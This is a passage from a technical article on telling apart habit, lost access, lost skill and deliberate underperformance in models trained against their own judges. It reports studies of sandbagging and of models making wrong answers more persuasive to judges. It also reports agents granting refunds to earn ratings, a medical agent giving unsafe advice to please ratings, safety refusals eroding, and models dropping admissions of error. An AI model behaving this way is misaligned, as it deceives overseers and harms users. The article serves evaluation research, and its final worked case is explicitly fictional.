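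The model may instead have lost access to the skill. Clear instructions and higher stakes should then make little difference, while a small change to the weights should bring the skill back. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes something close to this. Models that had learned to reason from repeated solutions lost much of their accuracy after a later stage of training. Forcing them to start reasoning recovered 41% of the extra loss after one kind of later training but only 6.5% after another, because they often stopped after a few lines or got stuck in loops. Twenty updates on correct solutions to new problems then closed 97% to 98% of the gap. The researchers had preregistered that they would drop the claim that the models had lost more than a habit if half the gap was recovered, and they did. But they note that the updates, which used mathematics problems, could have taught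 the models mathematics rather than restored access to a skill they still had.

If the judge rewarded a habit of answering quickly, the model should check its work least on the kinds of question where the judge gave lower scores for checking. A copy of the pre-loop model, trained for just as long with a judge that rewards checking, should keep checking its work. Testing the second prediction would distinguish a rewarded habit from general degradation during training, but it requires running the loop again.

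If a model is underperforming deliberately, its score should depend on what it has been told about the consequences of doing well. For example, Mistral Large scored lower on arithmetic when given a note warning about deployment. A tester can change only the note, keeping the question and format the same, and use an irrelevant note of the same length as a control. The warning shouldn't affect the score if the cause is habit or a loss of access to the skill. Failing to recover the skill doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because Jang and colleagues showed that a model can keep a skill suppressed during training meant to restore it.

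Only deliberate underperformance directly involves a goal, but a rewarded habit could also develop into one. To check for this, the tester can tell the model that the grader's preferences have changed, for example that it now prefers short answers after previously rewarding long ones. A model with only a habit will tend to keep writing long answers, while one that has come to pursue high scores will switch to short ones and should also try other ways to raise its score, such as flattering the grader. The tester also needs to run the same test on the model from before self-training, since any model that follows instructions will shorten its answers somewhat.

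More than one explanation can apply to the same loop at different stages. In the two-answer example, where each round squares the odds, the careful answer is only less likely after one round but almost unreachable after four. A rewarded habit can therefore become a loss of access if the loop runs long enough.

### A loop that made wrong answers more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) is the most detailed study of a model judging its own answers. (The Zhou who measured relearning savings is a different researcher.) In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions. It then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and those scoring at least 0.5 passed. Training adjusted LoRA adapters to make passing answers more probable than failing ones.

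A check compared each final answer with the known solution. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this check. On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Zhou produced the 20% accuracy on purpose, so it doesn't show that the model lost a skill. Zhou switched off the model's thinking mode and prompted it to return only a final answer and a brief trace, so that it would make plenty of mistakes for the judge to miss. Accuracy was already that low before the loop began. When the same model solved the problems without seeing another answer, as part of a different judging method, it got 93% of them right.

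The loop changed which errors the model made. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and gave it the wrong answers the model produced on 128 questions before and after training. The judge passed 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, though the number of wrong answers was almost the same. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

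A simple bound shows how far a judge's pass rate can drift from the truth. Write a for accuracy, f for the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and m for the share of correct answers that it fails. The pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

(1 − a)f − am,

which can't exceed 1 − a. The more often a model is wrong, the more room it has to mislead its judge.

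| Setting | Accuracy before the loop | Largest possible gap | Gap after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, brief answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, brief answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step answers | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, questions on common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The bound would hold for any judge, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. It identifies the settings at risk but doesn't explain why the loop comes so close to the limit when answers are short. To find out why, Zhou trained a comparison model in the same way but rewarded it for matching the known solutions. The gap moved by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by about 3 points. With the judge's scores as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation was therefore caused by the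 judge's scores rather than the training algorithm.

Judges outside the loop also passed wrong answers. The table gives the share that each one passed.

| Judge | Before the loop | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The model apparently learned to make the kind of mistake that language models in general accept. If it had found a trick that worked only on its own judge, the other judges should have caught more of its errors. Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers passed by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in that training either, from 56% to 85%.

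One of the paper's experiments points to something simpler than the learned deception its title could suggest. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let the judge pick the best. As the judge's choice widened from 1 program to 16, the gap between its verdict and the hidden tests grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The experiment involved no training, so the model's goals can't have changed. Selecting answers that look plausible is enough to fill the selection with plausible errors, and a self-training loop then makes such answers more frequent. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports much the same from reinforcement learning against mathematics judges, where the answers that exploited the judge were ordinary wrong solutions.

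When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, even the inflation appeared with only three of five seeds.

### Safety after self-training

Shao and colleagues, whose computer-using agent stopped avoiding phishing sites, also tested a loop called Absolute Zero, in which one model invents and solves coding problems and a program checks the solutions. Four Qwen2.5 models trained this way gained roughly 10 to 24 points on MATH-500. On a safety test of more than 21,000 harmful requests, their share of safe answers fell by 6 to 9 points. The two coding models refused about a third of requests for malicious programs before training, but only 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards.

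Nothing in the self-generated training data was explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the coding models on the correct solutions from the loop, without reinforcement learning, and its safety fell further. It scored 52% on a test where it had scored 70.5% originally and 63.5% after the loop. They suspect that the pressure to optimise for the task caused the decline. Every training prompt was a request to complete a task, and the reward always went to completing it, never to refusing. That would produce a habit of compliance without any change in the model's attitude to harm.

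They tried to repair three of their systems, one by training and two by prompting.

| What changed itself | Measure | Before | After | After repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Notes in the prompt (coding agent, 480B) | Refusals of risky code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Sequence of steps (coding workflow, 72B) | Refusals of risky code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

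The repair by training used 1,000 examples of preferred safe answers. Its 72% recovery figure is uncertain because, on a test of 400 requests, the loop had added only 18 unsafe answers and the repair removed 13. The true fraction may also be lower, because the pre-loop model didn't get the same safety training. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports far stronger repairs. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, three models complied with 98% to 99% of harmful requests, and a single safety example then brought each model slightly below its original rate. The Absolute Zero models had never been especially safe, which may be why their repair achieved less with far more data.

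The other two systems recovered least, even though their weights never changed, so a partial recovery by prompting doesn't show that a model has partly lost the skill. The repair for the 480-billion-parameter agent was an instruction to treat its notes as references, not rules. Removing the notes would have restored its original behaviour entirely.

The workflow may not involve any change in the model. Its optimised version makes three attempts and then chooses one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always picked a compliant attempt whenever there was one, the system would refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363³), which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues observed.

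The computer-using agent's results call for similar caution. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, but self-training also made it much better at ordinary tasks, raising its success rate from 13.0% to 40.5% in one code editor. A more capable agent will also complete more of the harmful tasks it attempts. How often it set out to do harmful tasks is a better measure of its goals, and that also rose in most risk categories.

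Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that such comparisons don't trace a failure to any particular change. Their benchmark gives an agent ordinary office and household tasks, during which it can rewrite its own instructions, memory procedures or tools. It then tests the agent's safety with rewriting switched off. An agent that never rewrites anything takes the same tests. They found failures that occurred only in the self-modifying agents and that a judge model could link to a specific saved change. They searched for tasks that would produce this result, so their figures show that such failures happen but not how often. A tester can go further and delete the suspect change, and if the agent behaves safely again, that change was the cause.

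### Recognising harm and refusing it

An agent that clicks on a phishing link may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and clicked anyway. An agent that can no longer recognise harm has lost a skill, but a change in behaviour, such as no longer refusing, could have any of the four explanations.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three open chat models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden state mostly reflects whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, it mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. To confirm this, they took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The models normally answered no. Pushing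 the hidden state in the direction associated with harm tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing it in the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests barely changed the internal signal for harm.

That suggests a simple pair of tests, which the tester runs on both checkpoints:

- For recognition, show the model a request or a web page in a fresh conversation and ask whether acting on it could cause harm. Half the items should be harmless, and some of those should sound alarming, so that a model that always answers yes gains nothing.
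- For refusal, give the model the same items as tasks, with no question about harm, and record what it does. Again, count refusals of the harmless items separately.

If the agent identifies phishing pages as well as it did before the self-training loop but clicks on them more often, it has kept the skill. If it can no longer identify them, the tester should try the usual recovery methods on recognition before concluding that the skill is lost.

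A model that rarely refuses can still be able to spot danger. When Shao and colleagues asked agents to turn public software projects into tools, Qwen3-235B refused only 7.3% of the projects containing hidden malicious code. It refused 69.0% when told to assess each project's safety first. But all 371 test projects were malicious, so a model that had simply started refusing more projects, safe or not, would also have scored well.

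A model that recognises harm and still complies may have lost access to refusal rather than adopted harmful goals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. Inside one such model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer as it had before, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved unsafe answers without any training, and a few safety examples restored refusals. Training on 100 harmless examples is unlikely to change a model's view of harm, so loss of access describes the result better. The network still represents the refusal, but it no longer reaches the output.

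### When the judge changes too

All these tests assume that somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a self-judging loop, the judge may get worse along with the model. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the human standard it is meant to apply, as the answers it grades change. If the judge shares weights with the model in training, the judge itself can change too.

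Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated these effects in a model that creates images and rates how well they match the prompt. In one version, the weights being trained also produced the ratings. In the other, a frozen copy of the original weights produced them. Before training, they set aside pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts, and they tested the judge on this fixed set at every checkpoint. With shared weights, the chance that the judge ranked a good image above a bad one fell from 81.2% to 63.0%, where guessing gives 50%. With frozen weights, it stayed the same because neither the judge nor the test set changed.

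Freezing the judge didn't stop the images from getting worse, though. An independent benchmark score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the damage came from the model exploiting weaknesses the judge had from the start. The frozen judge's rank correlation with outside scorers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.18, as the images moved away from the kind it started with. Retraining the judge on its own labels restored some agreement each time, but the peak agreement dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

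These results come from image generators, and judges don't always get worse. In *J-Zero* (2026), a language-model judge that trained alongside the model it scored improved slightly on a standard test of judging, from 92.61 to 93.95.

A tester can check a judge for lost skill much as they would any other model. They need a fixed set of answers collected before the loop and a fresh set from the current model, with the quality of both established by people or a checker. If the judge holds steady on the fixed set but does badly on the fresh one, it has kept its old skill and the new answers are too hard for it to judge. If it gets worse on the fixed set, the judge has changed, and the tester can try to restore its performance with its original instructions, then worked examples, then light fine-tuning. The tester should put the pre-loop judge through the same steps.

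Every such test should include a prompt that Chenyu Zhou used, which told the judge to write down its own answer first and to pass the other answer only if the two matched. The judge then passed 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution before scoring. A judge that answers first can pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share it passes can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The judge could tell right from wrong all along, but seeing the other answer first had interfered. Strictly speaking, the new prompt supplies a method, and it works only if the judge can solve the problem. A smaller model judging code did worse with it.

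If the judge has changed, the model's agreement with it is not evidence that the model has recovered the skill. The final score in any recovery test should therefore come from a checker, from people or from a judge outside the training loop.

### Direct evidence from agent–judge loops

Nobody appears to have published a full recovery test, with a pre-loop checkpoint and a never-learned control, on a model degraded by judging itself. The conclusions above combine evidence from loops where no one tried to reverse the damage with recovery experiments on models damaged in other ways.

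The closest example is an experiment by Raj and colleagues, who trained a model in three rounds and used a separate, frozen judge. After the first round, the model scored 50.4 (F1) at answering questions by quoting from a passage in an Indian language. Twenty steps of training on the judge's scores reduced that to 17.7. They then trained the model for another 20 steps to match the first-round checkpoint's word-by-word probabilities, with no reward, and the score rose to 47.1.

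The recovery fraction is 29.4/32.7, or 90%. The first-round score can serve as the ceiling because training a model to match itself teaches it nothing. But the older checkpoint could have taught the model the skill again, and 20 steps is as much training as the model took to lose it. Raj and colleagues report the result for one branch and one benchmark.

Raj and colleagues' data fit a rewarded habit better than a change of aims. Judge training made the answers much longer, and recovery training brought their median length back down to 26 characters, compared with 18 at the start. In one language, the judge-trained model got worse at quoting but about 5 points better at following instructions about a supplied passage, a task that calls for the kind of prose a judge would like. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge favoured fuller answers over short quotations, although they didn't measure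 its preference. Checking whether the long answers contained the right quotation would show how much of the loss was a matter of style.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examines a similar question in two commercial models. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at withholding advice from people who wanted only support. An instruction to reflect, validate and not advise unless asked raised GPT-5's score by about 1.5 points on the most cautious estimate, and the paper concludes that the default was overriding a retained skill. But the instruction describes the behaviour being tested, so the higher score mainly shows that GPT-5 can follow the instruction. The two models are also separate products, not checkpoints from one self-training loop.

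### Value drift or reward-shaped habits

It is reasonable to think that small loops do tell us about value drift, which doesn't require an explicit goal. The Absolute Zero models became less safe although the reward concerned only code, so a loop can change behaviour that nobody was scoring. The changes can also reinforce themselves. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds with a memory of past ratings. It behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60, it was giving refunds to earn ratings. People would normally say that an employee who did that had the wrong priorities.

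The argument that these changes are mere habit rests on how poorly they serve any goal. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a choice between using a tool, which deducted 0.7 units of reward, and reasoning directly, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units. The prompt included a record of earlier easy problems and their rewards, and the weights stayed fixed. After five easy problems, one agent's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. Per hard problem, it avoided about 0.20 units in deductions but lost about 0.70 in missed rewards. An agent that had come to pursue reward would not make that trade, whereas a habit carried over from the easy problems would explain it.

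Models can also drop such habits when the stakes are obvious. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, a medical agent's records showed that patients gave low ratings to advice to go to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed those ratings and recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot, but Claude 4 Sonnet, with similar records, told the patient to call an ambulance and explained that the ratings must have come from minor cases.

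For the self-training loops studied so far, habit explains more of the evidence than a goal does. In a deployed agent, a habit of granting refunds or running malicious code does the same harm as a preference for it. But a habit should fade as situations become less like the training data, while a model with a goal should keep pursuing it and use new methods where needed.

A model's own account of its values can't establish what its goals are. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, in one case for 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing in the prompts, though the wording changed. Stroganov points out that this measures the text of the prompts, not the models' behaviour.

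A developer could get better evidence of drift by removing the habit and checking whether another replaces it. For example, they could retrain Zhou's model with the hidden check until its persuasive arithmetic errors disappeared. If the model then began to produce more persuasive errors in code or essays than the pre-loop model given the same retraining, a habit confined to arithmetic would no longer be enough to explain its behavior.

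## A worked case with three skills

This case and its numbers are fictional, but it uses tests described earlier. A developer has trained a model for several rounds on a judge's scores. The model now writes fewer working programs, makes more arithmetic mistakes and rarely flags its own wrong answers. The developer has the pre-loop checkpoint and a comparable model that never learned to code or do this kind of arithmetic. The scores of the frozen control, a copy of the pre-loop model that got no further training, changed by no more than two points between evaluations, so noise doesn't explain the declines.

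### The measurements

The table gives each score as a proportion, with its standard error in parentheses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this layout and gives the formulas. The standard error of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Each coding or arithmetic score comes from its own set of 400 problems.

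Flagging is scored only on the questions a model gets wrong, so the tester keeps asking questions until each model has made 400 mistakes. If the tester stopped at 400 questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.55 would make only 180 mistakes, and the standard error on a flagging rate of 0.70 would rise from 0.023 to 0.034.

| Measurement | Coding | Arithmetic | Flagging wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
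| Pre-loop model | 0.60 (0.024) | 0.55 (0.025) | 0.70 (0.023) |
| Post-loop model | 0.25 (0.022) | 0.20 (0.020) | 0.10 (0.015) |
| Post-loop, worked examples in the prompt | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.22 (0.021) | – |
| Post-loop, prompt offering credit for flags | – | – | 0.65 (0.024) |
| Post-loop after 8 demonstrations | 0.60 (0.024) | 0.24 (0.021) | – |
| Pre-loop after 8 demonstrations | 0.62 (0.024) | 0.57 (0.025) | – |
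| Never-learned control before training | 0.24 (0.021) | 0.19 (0.020) | – |
| Never-learned control after 8 demonstrations | 0.27 (0.022) | – | – |
| Post-loop after 512 demonstrations | – | 0.48 (0.025) | – |
| Pre-loop after 512 demonstrations | – | 0.60 (0.024) | – |
| Never-learned control after 512 demonstrations | – | 0.47 (0.025) | – |

Coding and arithmetic both fell by 0.35 and flagging by 0.60. Each fall is more than ten times its standard error.

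If both checkpoints had answered the same 400 problems, the tester could compare them problem by problem and get a smaller standard error. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, Miller's paired formula gives a standard error of 0.023 for the fall in coding, instead of 0.033. Related problems make the error larger. If the 400 arithmetic problems came from 40 templates with ten variants each, and a model always got all ten variants right or all ten wrong, the true standard errors would be about three times those in the table.

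The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, which can be large with only eight demonstrations, so each score after training should be an average over several runs.

The case involves about a dozen comparisons. If nothing had changed, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) examined a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer significant after a correction for all 36 possible pairs. Here, the gains that decide the verdicts are at least seven times their standard errors, so a correction would not change the verdicts.

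### Coding

Worked examples in the prompt raise the coding score from 0.25 to 0.50 without any change to the weights. Training on eight demonstrations raises it to 0.60, and the same training takes the pre-loop model to 0.62. The recovery fraction, which compares the post-loop model's gain with the gap it had to close, is

(0.60 − 0.25) / (0.62 − 0.25) = 0.35/0.37, or about 0.95.

The estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, which gives a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.12. The never-learned control gained only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.031, so the demonstrations may have taught it nothing. The post-loop model gained 0.32 more than the control, with a standard error of 0.045. The model had kept its coding skill but stopped using it by default.

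The tester should decide what counts as recovery before running the test. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) decided beforehand to call a model's reasoning suppressed rather than lost if five training updates closed three-quarters of the gap to a comparison model. One update raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five closed 98% of the gap, while the comparison model's accuracy barely changed. To check that the training hadn't just taught the model mathematics, Sheikh tried twenty updates on ordinary chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, and these also closed almost the whole gap. In the fictional case, coding meets the same threshold even at the low end of its interval, which is just above three-quarters.

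*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a judge-trained model that kept a skill but stopped using it. Yue and Vance trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model's verdicts as the reward. Afterwards, the model refused to name 98% of the capitals it had previously known for former states such as Yugoslavia. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions. Blocking a phrase can't teach a model capitals, so this test doesn't need a never-learned control.

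The loss came from very few examples. Among 750 training questions, the model had correctly answered twelve about such capitals, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

The coding average could hide a similar gap. Suppose 20 of the 400 problems involve recursion, and the post-loop model still fails all of them after the eight demonstrations. If it would otherwise have solved 60% of them, these failures lower its overall score by only 0.03, which is less than the standard error of a difference between two scores. The tester should measure recovery separately for each type of problem, with enough problems of each type to detect a gap.

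### If the control had reached 0.55

Now suppose that the eight demonstrations had raised the never-learned control from 0.24 to 0.55, with every other coding result unchanged.

| | Control reaches 0.27 | Control reaches 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery fraction | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Control's gain | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Post-loop gain minus control's gain | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval for that difference | 0.23 to 0.41 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
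| Verdict | Retained and unused | Undecided |

The recovery fraction is the same because its formula doesn't include the control. But eight demonstrations are now enough to teach most of the skill to a model that never had it, so the post-loop model's recovery is no longer evidence that it kept the skill. It may still have the skill, since a model that had kept it would also score about 0.60. Its score of 0.50 with worked examples is also doubtful evidence that it kept the skill, because examples in the prompt might teach the skill too. To find out whether they do, the tester needs to give the control the same prompt.

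A control can learn this fast if the rest of its training has already taught it most of what the skill requires. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games, molecular formulas and web text while withholding the training signal for one skill at a time. One model had not learned to write the digit that closes a ring in a molecular formula, and gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two updates after they restored the training signal, the probability was 0.36.

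Prior learning still made a difference. In Marosi and Antal's comparison of chess models starting from the same level, those that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data as those that had learned it and then lost it. The advantage was less reliable for grammatical agreement in web text, where models without prior learning needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much. The tester should therefore repeat the coding test with one, two and four demonstrations, where the post-loop model is most likely to be ahead if it has retained the skill.

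A second control can show whether a model has a head start on the skill itself or learns everything quickly. Marosi and Antal scrambled the correct chess moves by a fixed rule to create a task just as hard to learn from scratch as the real one. Models that had never learned to respond to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled version as the real one. For coding, the tester could swap a programming language's keywords by a fixed rule and compare how fast each model learns the real and scrambled versions.

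### Arithmetic

Worked examples raise the arithmetic score from 0.20 to 0.22, and eight demonstrations raise it to 0.24. Neither gain is clearly above zero. The recovery fraction after eight demonstrations is 0.04/0.37, or about 0.11, with a standard error of 0.08. The gain of 0.04 might be real, but detecting a gain of that size with 80% power would take about 1,700 problems in each test.

After 512 demonstrations, the post-loop model scores 0.48 and the pre-loop model 0.60, so the fraction rises to 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. The never-learned control also gains 0.28 from the demonstrations, going from 0.19 to 0.47, so the post-loop model's late gain is no evidence that it retained the skill. Without the control, the 0.70 would suggest that the model had mostly retained the skill and needed more training to bring it out.

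The result doesn't prove loss either. The two gains are equal, but the 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.09 to 0.09, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. The control may also have caught up by 512 demonstrations, when the tester measured the gains. When Zhe Zhou retaught a model invented facts, the advantage of having learned them before peaked after about two updates and was nearly gone by the sixteenth.

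The next step is to test both models at sizes in between, such as 16, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations. If the advantage were as large as in the chess experiments, the post-loop model would reach about 0.47 with between 26 and 102 demonstrations, while the control needed 512. If the two models score the same at every size, there is little reason to think much of the skill survived.

The tester also needs to show that the recovery method can work on arithmetic. A copy of the pre-loop model with its arithmetic locked behind a password should recover the skill after the same eight demonstrations. If it doesn't, the post-loop model's failure to recover is only weak evidence that the skill is lost. Sheikh's results are another reason for caution. Prompting alone had suggested that the models had lost their competence, but further training restored it. For now, the verdict on arithmetic is undecided,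 leaning towards lost.

### Flagging wrong answers

The flagging rate falls from 0.70 to 0.10, then rises to 0.65 when the developer states in the prompt that flags earn credit. The remaining gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.033, so it could be noise. The developer then runs a second loop from the pre-loop checkpoint with the same training method, but rewards correct answers instead of high scores from the judge. In this loop, flagging does not fall. Chenyu Zhou used the same kind of comparison to show that a judge's scores had caused the judge's inflated pass rate.

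The simplest explanation is that the judge gave lower scores to answers that admitted a mistake, so the model learned to leave the admission out. The tester can check this by taking wrong answers in which the pre-loop model admitted a mistake, deleting the admissions, and having the judge score both versions. If the versions without admissions don't score higher, the explanation is probably wrong.

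The score of 0.65 shows that the model can still identify its mistakes only if it also leaves most of its correct answers unflagged. A model that responded to the prompt by flagging 65% of its answers at random would get the same score. The tester therefore has to count flags on correct answers too.

The prompt also combines a request for flags with an offer of credit. A model that had learned to pursue credit would start flagging again, but so would one that just follows instructions. The tester should try a prompt that asks for flags without mentioning credit, and give both prompts to the pre-loop model. If the plain request also brings the rate back to about 0.65, the offer of credit isn't needed to explain the recovery.

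The second loop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single loop without a fall could be luck. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times with the same method, rewarding only correct answers to arithmetic puzzles. The share of puzzles solved ended between 0.340 and 0.490, but the share of failures that the model admitted ended anywhere from 0.257 to 0.903. That share was 0.677 before training, and ten runs ended above it and ten below. In one run with a model from another family, the share of failures admitted ended at 0.072, so even a fall to 0.10 can happen without a judge.

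Repeating both loops would help show whether the reward caused the difference. If the reward had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that three judge-trained models each flagged less than all three models trained for correctness. With five of each, the chance would be 1 in 252.

The second loop should also withhold reward about as often as the judge did. Yue and Vance found that strictness alone caused some of the refusals in their experiment. When they combined an answer key with random rejections, so that Llama refused as often overall as it did under a strict judge, it stopped naming half of the former-state capitals it knew.

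Rewarding correct answers can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on mathematics with this kind of reward, then tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions. The models said "I don't know" to at most 16% of the questions in any set, and usually to almost none. Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the rate to between 70% and 99% for three of the models. Saying "I don't know" to an answerable question gives up any chance of a reward, while adding a flag after an answer doesn't directly reduce the reward. If flagging had fallen in the second loop too, the developer couldn't have attributed the drop to the judge alone.

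Loss of access is also a possible explanation. In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, the model admitted failures more often when the paragraph break that normally came before an admission was inserted. Telling it that a checker had found its answer wrong did not make admissions more consistent. A tester can insert into the fictional model's answers whatever normally comes before a flag. If flags return without any request or offer of credit, the model may have lost the usual route to a flag.

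The results support the view that the model leaves out flags from a habit the judge rewarded. They do not establish a lasting goal of hiding mistakes, since one sentence in the prompt almost completely reverses the behaviour. To find evidence of such a goal, the tester would need a setting where leaving out a flag doesn't help. For example, the tester could require a flag on every answer and check whether the model describes its serious mistakes as minor more often than the pre-loop model does.

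### From results to verdicts

In the table below, "a few demonstrations" means a number that barely helps the never-learned control.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that supplies neither answer nor method restores most of the score, or worked examples do so without helping the control. | Retained and unused | Change the reward or the stated consequences to find out why the default changed. |
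| Prompts fail, but a few demonstrations close at least three-quarters of the gap and the control barely improves. | Access lost | Train on the answer format alone, without the content of the skill. |
| Recovery levels off well below the pre-loop model's score but stays clearly ahead of the control. | Partly eroded | Try better demonstrations, then repeat the test on earlier checkpoints. |
| Prompts and a few demonstrations fail, and with more training the model learns no faster than the control. The same few demonstrations do restore a locked copy. | Lost | Test earlier checkpoints to find when the skill disappeared, and restart from one that still has it. |
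| The control improves as much as the post-loop model after a few demonstrations, or the method fails on the locked copy. | Undecided | Use fewer demonstrations in the first case and a stronger recovery method in the second. |

The verdict applies only to the checkpoint tested. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning suppressed a behaviour long before it damaged the internal representations behind it, so the same skill could move from the second row to the fourth as the loop continues.

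A result near a cut-off also belongs in the last row. If the coding fraction had been 0.80 with the same standard error of 0.09, its interval would have run from about 0.62 to 0.98, too wide to distinguish nearly full recovery from partial erosion. Halving the standard error would take about 1,600 problems per test instead of 400.
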